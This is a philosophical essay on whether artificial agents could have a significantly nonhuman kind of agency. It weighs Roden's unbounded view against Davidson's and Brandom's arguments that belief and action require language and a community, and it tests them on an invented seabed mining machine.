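# Could Artificial Agents Have a Significantly Nonhuman Kind of Agency?

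## What it would mean for an agent to be significantly nonhuman

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing or producing changes. Adult humans are the agents philosophers know best. They also speak, live among others of their kind, and can usually give reasons for what they do when asked. These may be features of agency itself or only of the human version of it. If anything that acts for reasons must speak and live among others, then we already know that any future robot or computer that acts for reasons will do both.

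The philosopher David Roden raises this question in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* about "posthumans", descendants of humanity that some technical process has made nonhuman. He counts artificial intelligences among the candidates. Some philosophers would limit in advance what such beings could be like. Roden's example is Daryl Wennemann, whose book *Posthuman Personhood* (2013) takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that agency consists in being able to justify one's actions by reasons and shared norms. An agent in this sense must be able to see itself as a member of a community. Roden points out that all posthuman agents would then live in some kind of society and, arguably, use a language. This would apply to robots, computers, and agents with strange bodies "or even stranger habits", so none of them could have an agency "significantly nonhuman in nature".

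On the bounded view, conditions known from human agency hold for every possible agent. Roden defends the unbounded view, on which nobody can know in advance what conditions hold for every possible agent.

By Wennemann's standard, an agent can have a very strange body and strange pursuits without being a significantly nonhuman kind of agent. A robot might have nine legs, sleep for a decade at a time and collect gravel. If it can explain what the gravel is for, and will listen when a neighbour objects to the pile, then by this standard it is the same sort of agent as the neighbour.

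### Actions, beliefs and desires

Luca Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), gives examples of things that happen to people without being their doing, such as being knocked over by a gust of wind or getting a nosebleed. Getting up after a fall is something a person does for a purpose. The person will try another way if the first attempt fails and will stop once upright. A dog chasing a ball also does something in this sense. Ferrero declines to define agency any further at the outset because the quick definitions fail. "The capacity to do things" explains nothing, and "the capacity to make things happen" is too broad, since it would count vinegar as an agent when it curdles milk.

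Most philosophers work with a narrower conception of agency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception. On this conception, every action is either intentional or derives from an intentional one. Suppose you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is still your action, because the same event was also you intentionally turning on the light. If you had fainted and fallen against the switch, neither turning on the light nor alerting the burglar would have been your action.

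The usual account of what makes an action intentional owes most to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He explained an action by a belief and a desire (or some other favourable attitude) that together show why the agent did it, and he called such a pair a "primary reason" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). For example, someone reaches for a glass because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that reaching will get her the water. The belief and desire make the movement intelligible and also cause it, but they have to cause it in the right way. In a well-known example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and forms the intention to let go. The intention so unnerves him that his grip slackens. He did not act, even though his state of mind caused the movement he intended.

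This causal account is possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, but it is unfinished. Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate kind of state that no combination of beliefs and desires can replace. A minority denies that reasons are causes. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) conceded that his essay on agency had asked for an analysis of the relation between a person and an event that makes the event an action, but had not provided one.

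Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes, which are states whose content a sentence can give, such as the belief *that the glass is within reach*. The sentence matters because the content has to fit the action under a particular description. A belief about water helps to explain a movement as reaching for a drink, but not the same movement as knocking over a vase. Language first becomes relevant to the dispute here, because if states with sentence-like content explain action, one may wonder whether a creature without sentences can have such states.

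A norm is a standard by which something done can be correct or incorrect, whether or not anyone has written it down. The rules of chess are norms, and so are the standards of good reasoning. A creature may fall short of a standard it knows nothing about, and it may also hold itself to one, which requires much more. Ferrero illustrates this with a chase. A dog that runs after you may have its reasons, but it does not recognise them as reasons, and there is no use in demanding that it justify itself. A human pursuer owes you an explanation and ought to stop if there is none to give. Holding oneself to a standard in this way is called answerability, which means being open to demands for reasons and able to assess and correct oneself in light of them.

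### The intentional stance

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so there is room for argument about when to attribute one. In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) began with a computer that plays chess. Its opponent could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. She could predict the move from the computer's program, assuming that nothing breaks. Or she could work out the best move for a player with the computer's information and the goal of winning, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called these the physical, design and intentional stances. He reported that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

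Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional stance as a method for predicting behaviour. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. As a working rule, the predictor assumes that it believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If this method reliably predicts a large amount of a thing's behaviour, Dennett counts that thing as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

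That standard sounds far too generous, and Dennett himself looked for counterexamples. A lectern does not qualify as a believer. One could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew it would stay put. A thermostat barely qualifies, with half a dozen belief-like states. Those states are barely about heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel dealers, it would be harder to interpret its states as being about anything except the temperature of its particular room. On this account, the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous, but it is a difference of degree.

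An obvious objection to Dennett's view is that it makes beliefs exist only from the viewpoint of a predictor who isn't clever enough to do the physics. Dennett responds by imagining Martians who can calculate the behavior of every particle on Wall Street. They foresee the exact finger movements and sounds with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares. But unless they also take the intentional stance, they miss that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the causal account require more than a pattern, and hold that a thing has beliefs only if it has inner states with the right content. Nothing obvious prevents a machine from passing Dennett's test, but if beliefs require such inner states, it is far from obvious that any machine has them.

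The intentional stance matters here because it leaves out much that is specific to humans. Dennett noted that chess players take it toward a computer without regard to what the computer is made of or whether it belongs to a community of moral agents. He then imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants are as unlike humans as you please, and may not run, sleep or listen. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can work out what they need and what they can detect, and start ascribing beliefs and desires to them, even if they don't talk. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from the human case.

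Language does affect what a creature can want, though. Dennett doubted that anything could come to desire a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without language. He also thought that words make people's mental states look more precise than they are. Someone who orders baked beans, for example, usually has no particular number of beans in mind. If that is right, sentences may be a poor model for belief in general, and an agent without language would lack less than it seems to.

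### Strange bodies, simple agents and capable ones

An artificial agent might be unlike a human being in several ways, and only one of them divides the bounded from the unbounded view.

An agent that seems nonhuman might be a humanlike agent in an odd body, like the gravel collector. Both sides accept that such an agent could exist. Dennett's aliens would also be humanlike agents if they turned out to argue and make excuses, whatever their bodies were like.

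A significantly nonhuman agent might be very simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists count a bacterium as a minimal agent because it regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself alive. Others reserve the word for more sophisticated beings. Taken literally, the bounded view covers *all* agents, so a bacterial agent should refute it, but its defenders can easily reply that they meant only agents that act for reasons. Wennemann, on Roden's reading, holds that true agency is personhood, which would exclude bacteria. The disagreement about bacteria is largely about how to use the word "agent".

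The serious dispute concerns an agent as capable as a human being that lacks language, society or answerability. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, describes beings that have at least as much "functional autonomy" as people but cannot answer to communal principles or norms. Functional autonomy is his measure of how well a self-maintaining system can use the world to keep going. Such a being would be too capable to dismiss as a simple organism. Either it acts for reasons, in which case the bounded view is false, or it lacks something essential despite its abilities, and the defender of the bounded view has to say what.

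It is easy to define "as capable as a human being" in a way that settles the question in advance. Ferrero's marks of what he calls full-blooded human agency include long-term planning, self-knowledge, accountability, a distinctively social form and the linguistic means to state one's reasons. If a capable agent must have all of these, a capable agent without language is impossible by definition. A fairer measure would use only what both sides can recognise: how varied the agent's goals are, how far ahead it prepares and how well it copes with surprises.

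The main disagreement is over whether those powers could survive without the others. Ferrero usefully distinguishes two possibilities. Richer kinds of agency may simply add powers to simpler kinds and leave the existing powers unchanged, in which case we can imagine taking language away and keeping the planning. Or reason may transform every power it joins, making human planning fundamentally different from animal foresight, in which case it makes no sense to imagine human planning without language.

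### A machine on the seabed

An invented example will make this easier to think about. No such machine exists, and every detail here is a stipulation.

A company once built an automatic mine on the ocean floor and then went bankrupt, but the mine kept running. It operates through several hundred detachable bodies (cutters, crawlers, pumps, sorting drums) that dock with one another, swap parts and separate. A single process controls them all. No body has goals of its own, and losing a crawler is about as serious for the machine as losing a fingernail is for a person. The machine digs ore, refines it and builds new bodies from the metal. It surveys seams years before it needs them. When a new type of cutter keeps jamming, it scraps the design and tries another, and it has rebuilt parts of its control process the same way.

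The machine has no language and has never met another agent. Signals pass between its bodies, but they work like the impulses in an animal's nerves, not like messages between agents. If a diver came down and asked why it had closed the eastern shaft, the machine couldn't recognize the sound as a question.

The intentional stance still works well on the machine. Suppose the diver notices fresh cracks along a slope that the machine's sensors pass every hour. Without knowing anything about its circuits, she can predict that the crawlers will leave the slope before the next tremor and that the machine will open a longer route to the same ore. If many such predictions reliably come true, Dennett would call the machine a believer. A realist would first want to examine the control process to see whether anything in it represents the slope.

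Ferrero describes another idea of agency, on which it is fundamentally self-maintenance. The machine does very well by that standard, unless maintaining oneself requires a living metabolism. On a further idea, agency is a matter of responding to reasons, and this is where a defender of the bounded view will object most strongly. The machine scrapped the cutter that jammed, but the description so far does not settle whether it recognised a mistake or a bad result merely pushed it into a new state. Adding more crawlers to the story will not settle this either.

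The bounded view imposes three conditions that the machine appears to fail:

- a social condition, that an agent must belong among other agents;
- a linguistic condition, that it must have a language;
- a normative condition, that it must answer to norms.

The machine seems to fail all three conditions, so someone who refuses to call it an agent may have any one of them in mind. Small changes to the example separate the conditions. If there were a second mine on the next ridge, and the two machines divided the seabed by advancing and retreating without exchanging signals, they would have some sort of society but no language. If the original machine kept a log in a code with a proper grammar that only it read, it would seem to have language without society, though some philosophers will deny that a code with one reader is a language. If it had a loudspeaker that produced fluent English about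 the eastern shaft, but nothing anyone said in reply ever changed where it dug, it would have sentences but no answerability. An argument for one condition therefore does not establish another without a further premise connecting them, such as that only speakers can have beliefs, or that only a community can make anything correct or incorrect. Much of the case for the bounded view consists of arguments for such premises.

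Each condition also has a weaker and a stronger version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that relationships are causally necessary for developing personal autonomy from the claim that they are part of what autonomy is. The same distinction applies to agency. Human children need other people to become competent agents, but a manufacturer might build into a machine what children have to learn. Only the stronger claim, that company or speech is part of what it is to be an agent, would count against the seabed machine's being an agent.

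Describing the machine does not show that it could exist. "Such agents are possible", "we cannot rule them out" and "some exist" are separate claims, but people confuse them. A real example would establish all three, but being unable to rule such agents out does not show that they are possible, let alone that any exist. A chess player who cannot rule out a forced mate may be looking at a position that has none. Similarly, finding a hole in the argument for the bounded view shows only that this argument does not exclude the machine, and a better argument might.

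Roden asserts that there could be posthumans, though he wrote in 2018 that there were none yet and no substantive information about them. His unbounded view is a claim about what anyone can know beforehand, and he leaves it to experience or engineering to settle what such agents would be like. Defenders of the bounded view have more to prove. They have to show that a speechless, solitary, unanswerable agent of human ability is impossible in principle, not just that nobody has built the seabed machine or ever will. The story of the mine, if it really describes an agent, would then have to contain a contradiction.

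## The view that belief requires language and other speakers

Donald Davidson's work on belief suggests where such a contradiction might lie. Anyone who calls the seabed machine an agent will say something like "it digs to the east because it wants ore and believes there is ore there." Davidson argued that only a creature that talks with others can have beliefs. If he was right, a machine with no language and no one to talk to has no beliefs, and so it never does anything for a reason.

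Davidson gave the argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and returned to it in "Rational Animals" and several later essays. Roden rejects the conclusion but counts "Thought and Talk" among the clearest arguments for tying thought to the ability to assess what others think.

### The steps of the argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. To believe something is to hold it true.
2. Holding something true requires a grasp of the possibility that it is false.
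3. Grasping that possibility requires the concept of belief, the idea of a state that can be right or wrong.
4. A creature has this concept only if it can use it, by crediting others with true or false beliefs about the same things.
5. Crediting others with beliefs requires a language shared with them.

It follows, in Davidson's view, that only creatures that share a language have beliefs. In *Racionalne životinje*, the Bosnian translation of "Rational Animals", he holds that a creature that could not express many thoughts in words, or interpret the words of others, would have no thoughts at all. But he denies that thinking is just a kind of talking, and he sees no reason to hold that people cannot have thoughts they are unable to express.

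The argument also applies to action because desires and intentions depend on beliefs. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, points out that people would not want to make money unless they believed it would help them get things they need or value. Intentions come out of practical reasoning, however implicit. For example, someone might reason that sharp knives are better than dull ones, and that this knife is sharp and that one is dull, so this one is better. Someone with no beliefs about the knives could not reason this way. On the standard conception of agency, then, a creature without beliefs never acts. Davidson thus offers a single argument for the linguistic and social conditions on agency, and for part of the normative one, since a believer must at least understand that its beliefs can be incorrect.

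### What exactly does the dog believe?

Part of the case that belief requires language concerns how finely beliefs differ from one another. We say that a dog knows its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? In a passage of "Thought and Talk" that Roden quotes, Davidson answers that we have "no real idea how to settle, or make sense of, these questions". We do have an idea how to settle them for a person. A cashier who has not heard about Mr Smith's promotion may believe that he is home without believing that the president is, and her answers will show this if we ask her.

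The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it correct to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson adds that the oak is the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Even if we say only that the dog believes *of that tree*, whatever we call it, that the cat went up it, the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, Davidson says, the dog would need many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but if a creature had none of them, we would have no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree.

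This is a reason not to credit a dog with *our* beliefs, but a much weaker reason not to credit it with any beliefs at all. Davidson himself concedes that such considerations suggest, but do not prove, that thought requires language. As Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), beliefs and sentences both have finely distinguished contents, but believers would need sentences only if nothing else could distinguish contents in that way. Behaviour can distinguish some of them. Suppose the seabed machine closes a shaft that is both unstable and nearly empty. To find out which fact mattered, a diver can watch what the machine does with a shaft that is unstable but rich, and with another that is stable but empty. No similar experiment will show whether a dog thinks of its master as a bank president, because banks make no difference to anything a dog does, but the dog may simply have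 fewer and coarser beliefs than ours.

People also predict what dogs and even frogs will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and they often have no better method. Davidson grants this, but compares it to explaining the path of a heat-seeking missile. An observer who didn't know how the missile was built might have no better explanation than that it wanted to destroy the aeroplane. The observer would be justified in saying this but wrong, because only the missile's designers wanted to destroy aeroplanes. On Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, a system really has beliefs if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. Koo (2007), in *The Possibility of Philosophical Anthropology*, traces the difference to Davidson's narrower aim, which was primarily to explain how we understand speakers.

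Davidson therefore has to say what the missile and the dog both lack, and his answer is the idea of a mistake.

### Correcting a mistake without thinking about it

According to Davidson, to have a concept is to judge that something falls under it, and a judgment can be wrong from the point of view of the creature that makes it. An earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison was only a stimulus that caused the worm to eat. Nor does a creature have the concept of the edible merely because it learns to avoid certain foods. If telling things apart were enough for having concepts, Davidson says, we would have to credit sunflowers with the concepts of day and night.

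The weakest step in the argument is the one from having beliefs to having the concept of belief. Beliefs can clearly be false, but it is much less clear that a believer must understand this. Suppose the seabed machine's survey indicates ore at forty metres, but the drill brings up basalt. The machine changes its map, checks two neighbouring surveys that relied on the same instrument, and sends the crawlers elsewhere. It has corrected an error and some of the error's consequences, but it has dealt only with rock and equipment, and nothing it did requires it to think about its own beliefs.

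Davidson replies with an example about surprise. He believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. He would not have been surprised if he had merely stopped believing that the coin was there. Surprise requires him to be aware that what he now believes differs from what he believed before, and that awareness is a belief about a belief. He adds that having any single belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprise of this kind.

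Davidson tests the idea on a case that resembles the seabed machine. Donald Weiss, arguing against Malcolm, imagined Arthur, a super-dog from another planet who lives alone on Earth, has no language and has never dealt with another creature. Observers watch him through a one-way mirror. Arthur finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He tries again more slowly and fails again. He paces, sits down and stares ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up and piles far more wood on the fire, and this time the metal bends. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson thinks Weiss's description begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them.

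This concession is risky for Davidson because Arthur is speechless and solitary. Davidson now needs a reason to deny that what happened behind the mirror was surprise. Surprise can mean a reaction to a mismatch between what a creature expected and what it finds, which requires only an expectation and a comparison. Roskies argues that monkeys and infants who cannot yet speak show surprise in this sense. Surprise can also mean the realisation that one was wrong. This does involve the concept of belief, but Davidson asserts that every believer must be capable of it and does not show why. In a later essay, "The Problem of Objectivity", he says that nobody can be surprised, or even expect anything, without already having the concept of objective truth. If surprise is understood this way, it cannot serve as an independent test, because an observer would have to know whether Arthur has the concept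 before calling him surprised.

Roskies finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "concept of belief". It might mean the ability to recognise that someone else has a false belief. Many psychologists think that children acquire this ability at about four, yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and few people would deny that they have beliefs. Other researchers think that infants have the ability before they can talk, in which case it does not depend on language. Either way, one of the argument's premises fails. The phrase might instead mean only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, which Roskies thinks infants and some animals show without language. On a third reading, between these two, a believer must be able to attribute to others beliefs that explain what they do. Roskies admits that the evidence about animals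 is less clear on this reading. She thinks the argument seems sound only because its readers shift between these meanings.

Davidson could answer that an infant who stares at a mismatch, even for a long time, is only reacting to it and does not appreciate anything. This is partly right. A state that only set off digging would hardly be a belief about ore. It comes closer to being one if the machine can test it, weigh it against other surveys, and give it up when the drill brings up the wrong rock. A machine that does these things treats the state as answerable to the world, but it could do them all without ever thinking "my belief was false". It needs only a thought about ore, such as "there is no ore here after all". Davidson has described an ability that adult humans have and that reflective thinkers must have, but he has not shown that every believer needs it.

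### How a second creature fixes what a thought is about

The last step of the argument is that having the idea of a mistake requires language. Davidson admits that he does not know how to prove this. Communication would be enough for a creature to grasp the difference between what it believes and what is true, because speakers who disagree must be thinking about the same thing and see that they cannot both be right about it. He cannot think of another way to grasp that difference, and he supports his suspicion that language is necessary with an account of how thoughts come to be about anything.

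When a solitary animal responds to cows, nothing about the animal alone makes its response about cows. Pointing to what normally causes the response doesn't settle the matter because, as Davidson observes in *Externalisms*, the causes form a chain that runs from the Big Bang through the cow to the stimulation of the animal's nerves. We pick out the cow because cows interest us.

A second animal changes this, because the two animals share the cow but not their nerve endings or the light that enters their eyes. The cow is the common cause of their responses. Davidson calls this triangulation, and it also requires each creature to respond to the other's responses. In his example, two lionesses corner a gazelle, and each watches both the gazelle and how the other lioness reacts when the gazelle changes direction. If one usually responds as the other does and then fails to, the lionesses themselves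 can notice the difference, as an outside observer could. Davidson thinks this makes room for the idea of error.

Davidson holds that the triangle, in which two creatures respond to each other and to a shared object, is necessary for thought but not sufficient. He gives the example of an African bird that craves honey. It leads human hunters to a hive, corrects their course when they stray, and shares the honey when they break the hive open. He sees no reason to credit the bird with the idea that a belief might be false. He says that linguistic communication must be added, but calls this answer unhelpful because anything that has language already has thought. He thinks we probably can't explain how a learner gets from a difference in responses to the idea of a mistake.

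Roskies raises two objections. The first is that triangulation does not seem to require speech, since joint action might serve the same purpose. The second is that before I can use another creature to check my view of the world, I must already take that creature to be part of the world and not just part of how things seem to me. The second objection is serious if triangulation is meant to explain how a creature first gets the idea of an objective world, but less serious if, as Davidson says elsewhere, knowledge of other minds and of a shared world emerge together. In that case, though, triangulation describes what thinkers like us have and gives little reason to think that there could be no other kinds of thinker.

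Davidson's own analogy makes the difficulty worse. He says that a person stuck in one place could tell in which direction an object lay but not how far away it was, whereas someone free to move can triangulate. But a surveyor can take both bearings herself by walking from one hilltop to another. The seabed machine is in an even better position, because it can send two crawlers to opposite sides of a boulder at the same moment, so that their signals have a common cause. If the signals conflict, the control process can send a third crawler and discover that one of the sensors is faulty. Davidson would say that the crawlers are parts of one creature, and that a bad sensor reading, like a numb finger, is not a difference of opinion. That may be so, but he needs to explain why disagreement between two creatures can give rise to the idea of error when disagreement between two crawlers, or between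 last year's survey and this year's, cannot. He also thinks that thought requires language, so although the second mine on the next ridge might complete the triangle, he would still deny that either machine had thoughts if they had no language.

### What Davidson asks of a machine

None of this excludes machines as such. In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asks what one could take away from a person and still have a thinker. He concludes that a thinker need not have been born or be made of flesh. If he discovered that Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he writes, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. Size and shape matter only if they interfere with communication. But a thinker does need a history, because nothing can have a thought about stars or squid unless that thought traces back in some way to encounters with stars or squid. Davidson accepts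 that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would have no thoughts, even though it would greet his friends in what sounded like English.

Davidson then asks what one would have to add to a computer. A machine that plays chess would need to want to win, which requires an understanding of winning in general, of rules, and of activities pursued for their own sake. A computer may correctly report that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it does not know this unless it knows what a flight is, where Turin is, and that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thinks that one could add all this in principle. Until someone does, the computer may represent information, ends and strategies without having any of them. He also thinks that reading its program would not show whether it has them, because no strict laws connect descriptions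 of a mind with descriptions of a mechanism.

Davidson's essay "Turing's Test" applies the same standard to conversation. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a computer and a woman and try to tell which was which. Davidson simplifies the test to a single hidden object and asks whether the interrogator could discover that it thinks. If the object answers in perfect English and shows knowledge of the world, thought must lie behind the answers, but it might be the programmer's. The programmer may have connected the words with things, while the machine only connects words with other words. To find out, the interrogator has to bring the object into the open and watch how its words relate to things that both of them can perceive. Even then, a device that says "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks past may do so only because someone installed the right sensors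 and program, and it does not mean *dog* if it has never dealt with dogs.

*Davidson on Turing* rejects this reasoning as fallacious. Even if some concepts require causal contact with their objects, and a machine without that contact lacks those concepts, it does not follow that a thing needs such contact to be rational at all. The objection is good when applied to rationality in general, since a machine might reason about numbers without causal contact with any particular object. It is weaker when applied to a machine that is supposed to want ore, because such a machine needs thoughts about ore.

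### The verdict on the seabed machine

The mine's history counts in its favor, since it has located, dug and refined ore for years, unlike a computer that someone has merely loaded with sentences about mining. The mine's metal bodies and its manufacture do not count against it.

Davidson would still deny that it thinks. "The Problem of Objectivity" opens with an imagined robot very like it, designed to survive bad weather, hostile terrain and enemies, and to find its own energy. The robot can move about, handle objects, defend itself and learn. Davidson says none of this amounts to thought. The robot makes mistakes, but they are mistakes "only from our point of view", because we built it for our own purpose. It has no concept of the difference between how things seem and how they are.

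The mine is a harder case for Davidson than the robot or the missile, because its makers' purposes explain less of what it does. They wanted ore, but they did not design the cutters it uses now, and their wishes do not explain why it scrapped the type that jammed. Davidson could not dismiss its apparent beliefs as derived from the engineers' beliefs. He would have to rely entirely on the claims that the mine, despite its revisions, never grasps that it was wrong, and that only talking with others could have taught it to do so.

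Davidson can accept that such a machine could exist and be as resourceful as a person. He allows that nature could equip a creature "as capable as we are of unrehearsed, adaptive behavior" to keep itself safe and comfortable without any thought. His example is the fly, whose eyes control a pair of small gyroscopic organs that steady its flight, so that it dodges the swatter with great precision. On his view, the mine does the same on a larger scale when it clears its crawlers off the slope before a tremor. It has no belief that the slope will give way and no intention of saving the crawlers, so clearing the slope is not an action, and the mine is not an agent. His verdict might change if the mine had a language and someone to speak it with, but not if it merely had more crawlers or better surveys.

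## The view that agents must belong to a community with shared norms

The American philosopher Robert Brandom agrees with Davidson that nothing without a language has beliefs, but he differs on where error comes from. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), error arises when one person makes a claim and another holds her to it. As Roden explains, Brandom treats beliefs as social statuses rather than sentences in the head, so having a belief is more like owing money than having a headache. On this account, the seabed machine has no beliefs because there is nobody to whom it could owe a justification.

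### Three moves in a language

Brandom builds on an idea of Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1954 compared speaking a language to playing a game, with rules for entering the game, moving within it and leaving it. A speaker enters from perception when she sees a ripe tomato and says "This is red". She moves within the game by inference, for instance from "This is red" to "This is coloured". She leaves through action when she concludes that she should pick the tomato, and picks it.

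On this view, the meaning of a sentence is its role in these moves. Roden quotes Brandom's phrase for a remark like "This is red", which is "noninferentially elicited but inferentially articulated". Seeing a tomato can prompt the remark without any reasoning, but the remark is about colour only because the speaker can reason from it. A trained parrot might squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person does, but it never concludes that they are coloured, and it sees nothing wrong with squawking "green" at them as well. Brandom would say that the parrot has responded to something red without claiming anything.

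A computer's program also determines which state follows which, and Roden thinks this similarity helps explain why some materialist philosophers find the theory attractive. But each step in a computer causes the next, whereas the rules of a language permit or require steps that a speaker may fail to take. Someone who calls the tomato red and denies that it has any colour has made a mistake, even if every cell in his brain is working normally. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. One explanation, from Brandom's theory, is that a move changes what other speakers may hold you to.

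### How speakers keep score

Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each speaker keeps track of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to. A commitment is something a speaker has to stand by and defend if challenged. An entitlement is the right to a commitment. She may gain it by seeing that something is so, inferring it properly or hearing it from someone reliable. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom says the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge.

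To adapt an example of Roden's, suppose that Ana and Ben are outside a newspaper office while a masked figure in a red costume climbs the front of it. Ana says that Spiderman is climbing the building. She has a clear view, so Ben treats her as entitled to the claim. The claim commits her to whatever follows from it, such as that somebody is climbing the building. Ben knows that Spiderman is Peter Parker, one of the paper's photographers. On Ben's score, Ana has therefore committed herself to the claim that Peter Parker is climbing the building, but on her own score she hasn't, because she doesn't know that the two are the same man.

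Ben now says that he has just left Peter Parker in the canteen. On Ben's score this conflicts with what Ana said, but on hers it does not, because she thinks Peter Parker, a photographer, can be in the canteen while Spiderman is on the wall. She accepts the claim on Ben's authority, and can refer anyone who challenges it to Ben.

Then Ben tells her that Spiderman is Peter Parker. If she believes him, she is committed to Parker being in two places at once, so she cannot keep asserting both claims. She could challenge Ben about the canteen, but instead she says that somebody *dressed as* Spiderman is climbing the building. She has withdrawn her first claim and made a weaker one, which her eyesight still entitles her to make. When she adds that she will call the police, she takes on a practical commitment, so Ben can ask her why if she then puts her phone away.

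Ana was wrong by Ben's score before she was wrong by her own, and there was no official score to consult. Like Davidson, Brandom dislikes the picture in which a single speaker faces a "we" that has already fixed what every word means. The inferences a word supports depend partly on what else each speaker believes, so people who understand one another well may still keep different scores. Brandom therefore requires only a community of speakers who hold one another to account. It needs no rulebook or common way of life, and two members would presumably be enough.

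The account covers action as well as talk. Brandom takes from Kant the ideas that we are responsible for both our judgments and our actions, and that concepts are the rules that determine what we have made ourselves responsible for. Ana's call to the police is an action because it fulfills a commitment that she has undertaken and could be asked to defend. A sneeze would not count as an action because it would not change anyone's score.

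### Why a simple machine's beliefs are derived

Brandom accepts much of what Dennett says about interpretation, but objects that interpreting something requires thought, and that Dennett never explains what a creature must be like to do it. A robot that runs a maze and a frog that catches flies are both believers by Dennett's test. According to Roden, Brandom holds that they have beliefs only for whoever interprets them, much as marks on paper have meaning only for readers. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. If all intentionality were derived, every interpreter would need a further interpreter to think anything, and the series would never end. Some creatures must therefore have original intentionality, meaning thoughts that do not depend on an interpreter.

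Brandom attributes original intentionality to creatures that can assess reasons, both their own and those of others, and he calls these creatures sapient. Merely sentient creatures, such as frogs, parrots and maze robots, respond to their surroundings in discriminating and useful ways, but an observer supplies the content of their responses.

The regress argument shows only that somebody must have original intentionality if anybody has the derived kind, not that frogs lack it. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet goes hungry whether or not anyone is watching, and one might think this is enough to make the snap a mistake for the frog. To disagree, Brandom has to rely on his theory of meaning, on which nothing in the frog's behaviour amounts to the thought that there is a fly, because the frog draws no conclusions from there being one. Anyone who doubts that all content consists in inference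 can accept the regress argument and still hold that frogs have original intentionality.

The same reasoning shows that Brandom is not prejudiced against artefacts. What he says about the maze robot applies equally to the frog, which nobody built, and a robot that really kept score would have thoughts of its own no matter who built it. It is hard to explain how creatures without minds could ever have begun to treat one another as committed to anything, and this difficulty is central to Roden's case against Brandom.

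### Agency as personhood

Wennemann, who equates true agency with personhood, draws a similar requirement from moral philosophy. He takes from Vincent Punzo's *Reflective Naturalism* (1969) the idea that a person is someone who sees things as a member of a community. On this view, the capacity to justify himself makes someone a person, whether or not he uses it. A swindler who never gives an honest reason is still a person, and we blame him because he could have given one.

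Personhood in this sense is a status rather than a kind of substance, which is why Wennemann can extend it to robots. Wolfendale's *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* traces this way of thinking to Kant's revision of Descartes. Descartes asked what sort of substance could represent the world, whereas Kant asked what something must be able to do to count as responsible for representing it correctly. On this view, anything with those abilities qualifies, whatever it is made of.

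Wennemann requires something that Brandom's scorekeepers might lack, an understanding of oneself as one member among others. But he offers less to someone who doubts that agency requires any of this. If "true agency" simply means personhood, then the solitary mine is not a true agent, but this tells us only that we should not blame it or make contracts with it. It leaves open whether the mine can want ore or plan a tunnel. Brandom makes the stronger claim that without shared norms, wants and plans would have no content. The bounded view needs Brandom's argument, or one like it, to be more than a proposal about what to call an agent.

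### Freeing reason from the human animal

Reza Negarestani, Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale hold a version of this view and are enthusiastic about strange new minds. Wolfendale calls their project rationalist inhumanism. He starts from the old definition of man as the rational animal. Many critics of humanism drop the rational part of this definition and look for agency throughout nature, in animals, machines and matter, whereas the inhumanists keep it and argue that rationality never depended on being an animal.

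Wolfendale supports this with a history of how reason could have arisen. The simplest systems have drives. A plant's roots, for example, use hormonal signals to search the soil for water without representing the soil. Some animals gather information from many drives into a common store, which gives them something like a model of their surroundings. Wolfendale calls this simulation. When the model includes the animal and its possible movements, the animal can select among those movements, which he calls control. Simulation and control evolved to solve particular problems, and they work only within the limits of those problems.

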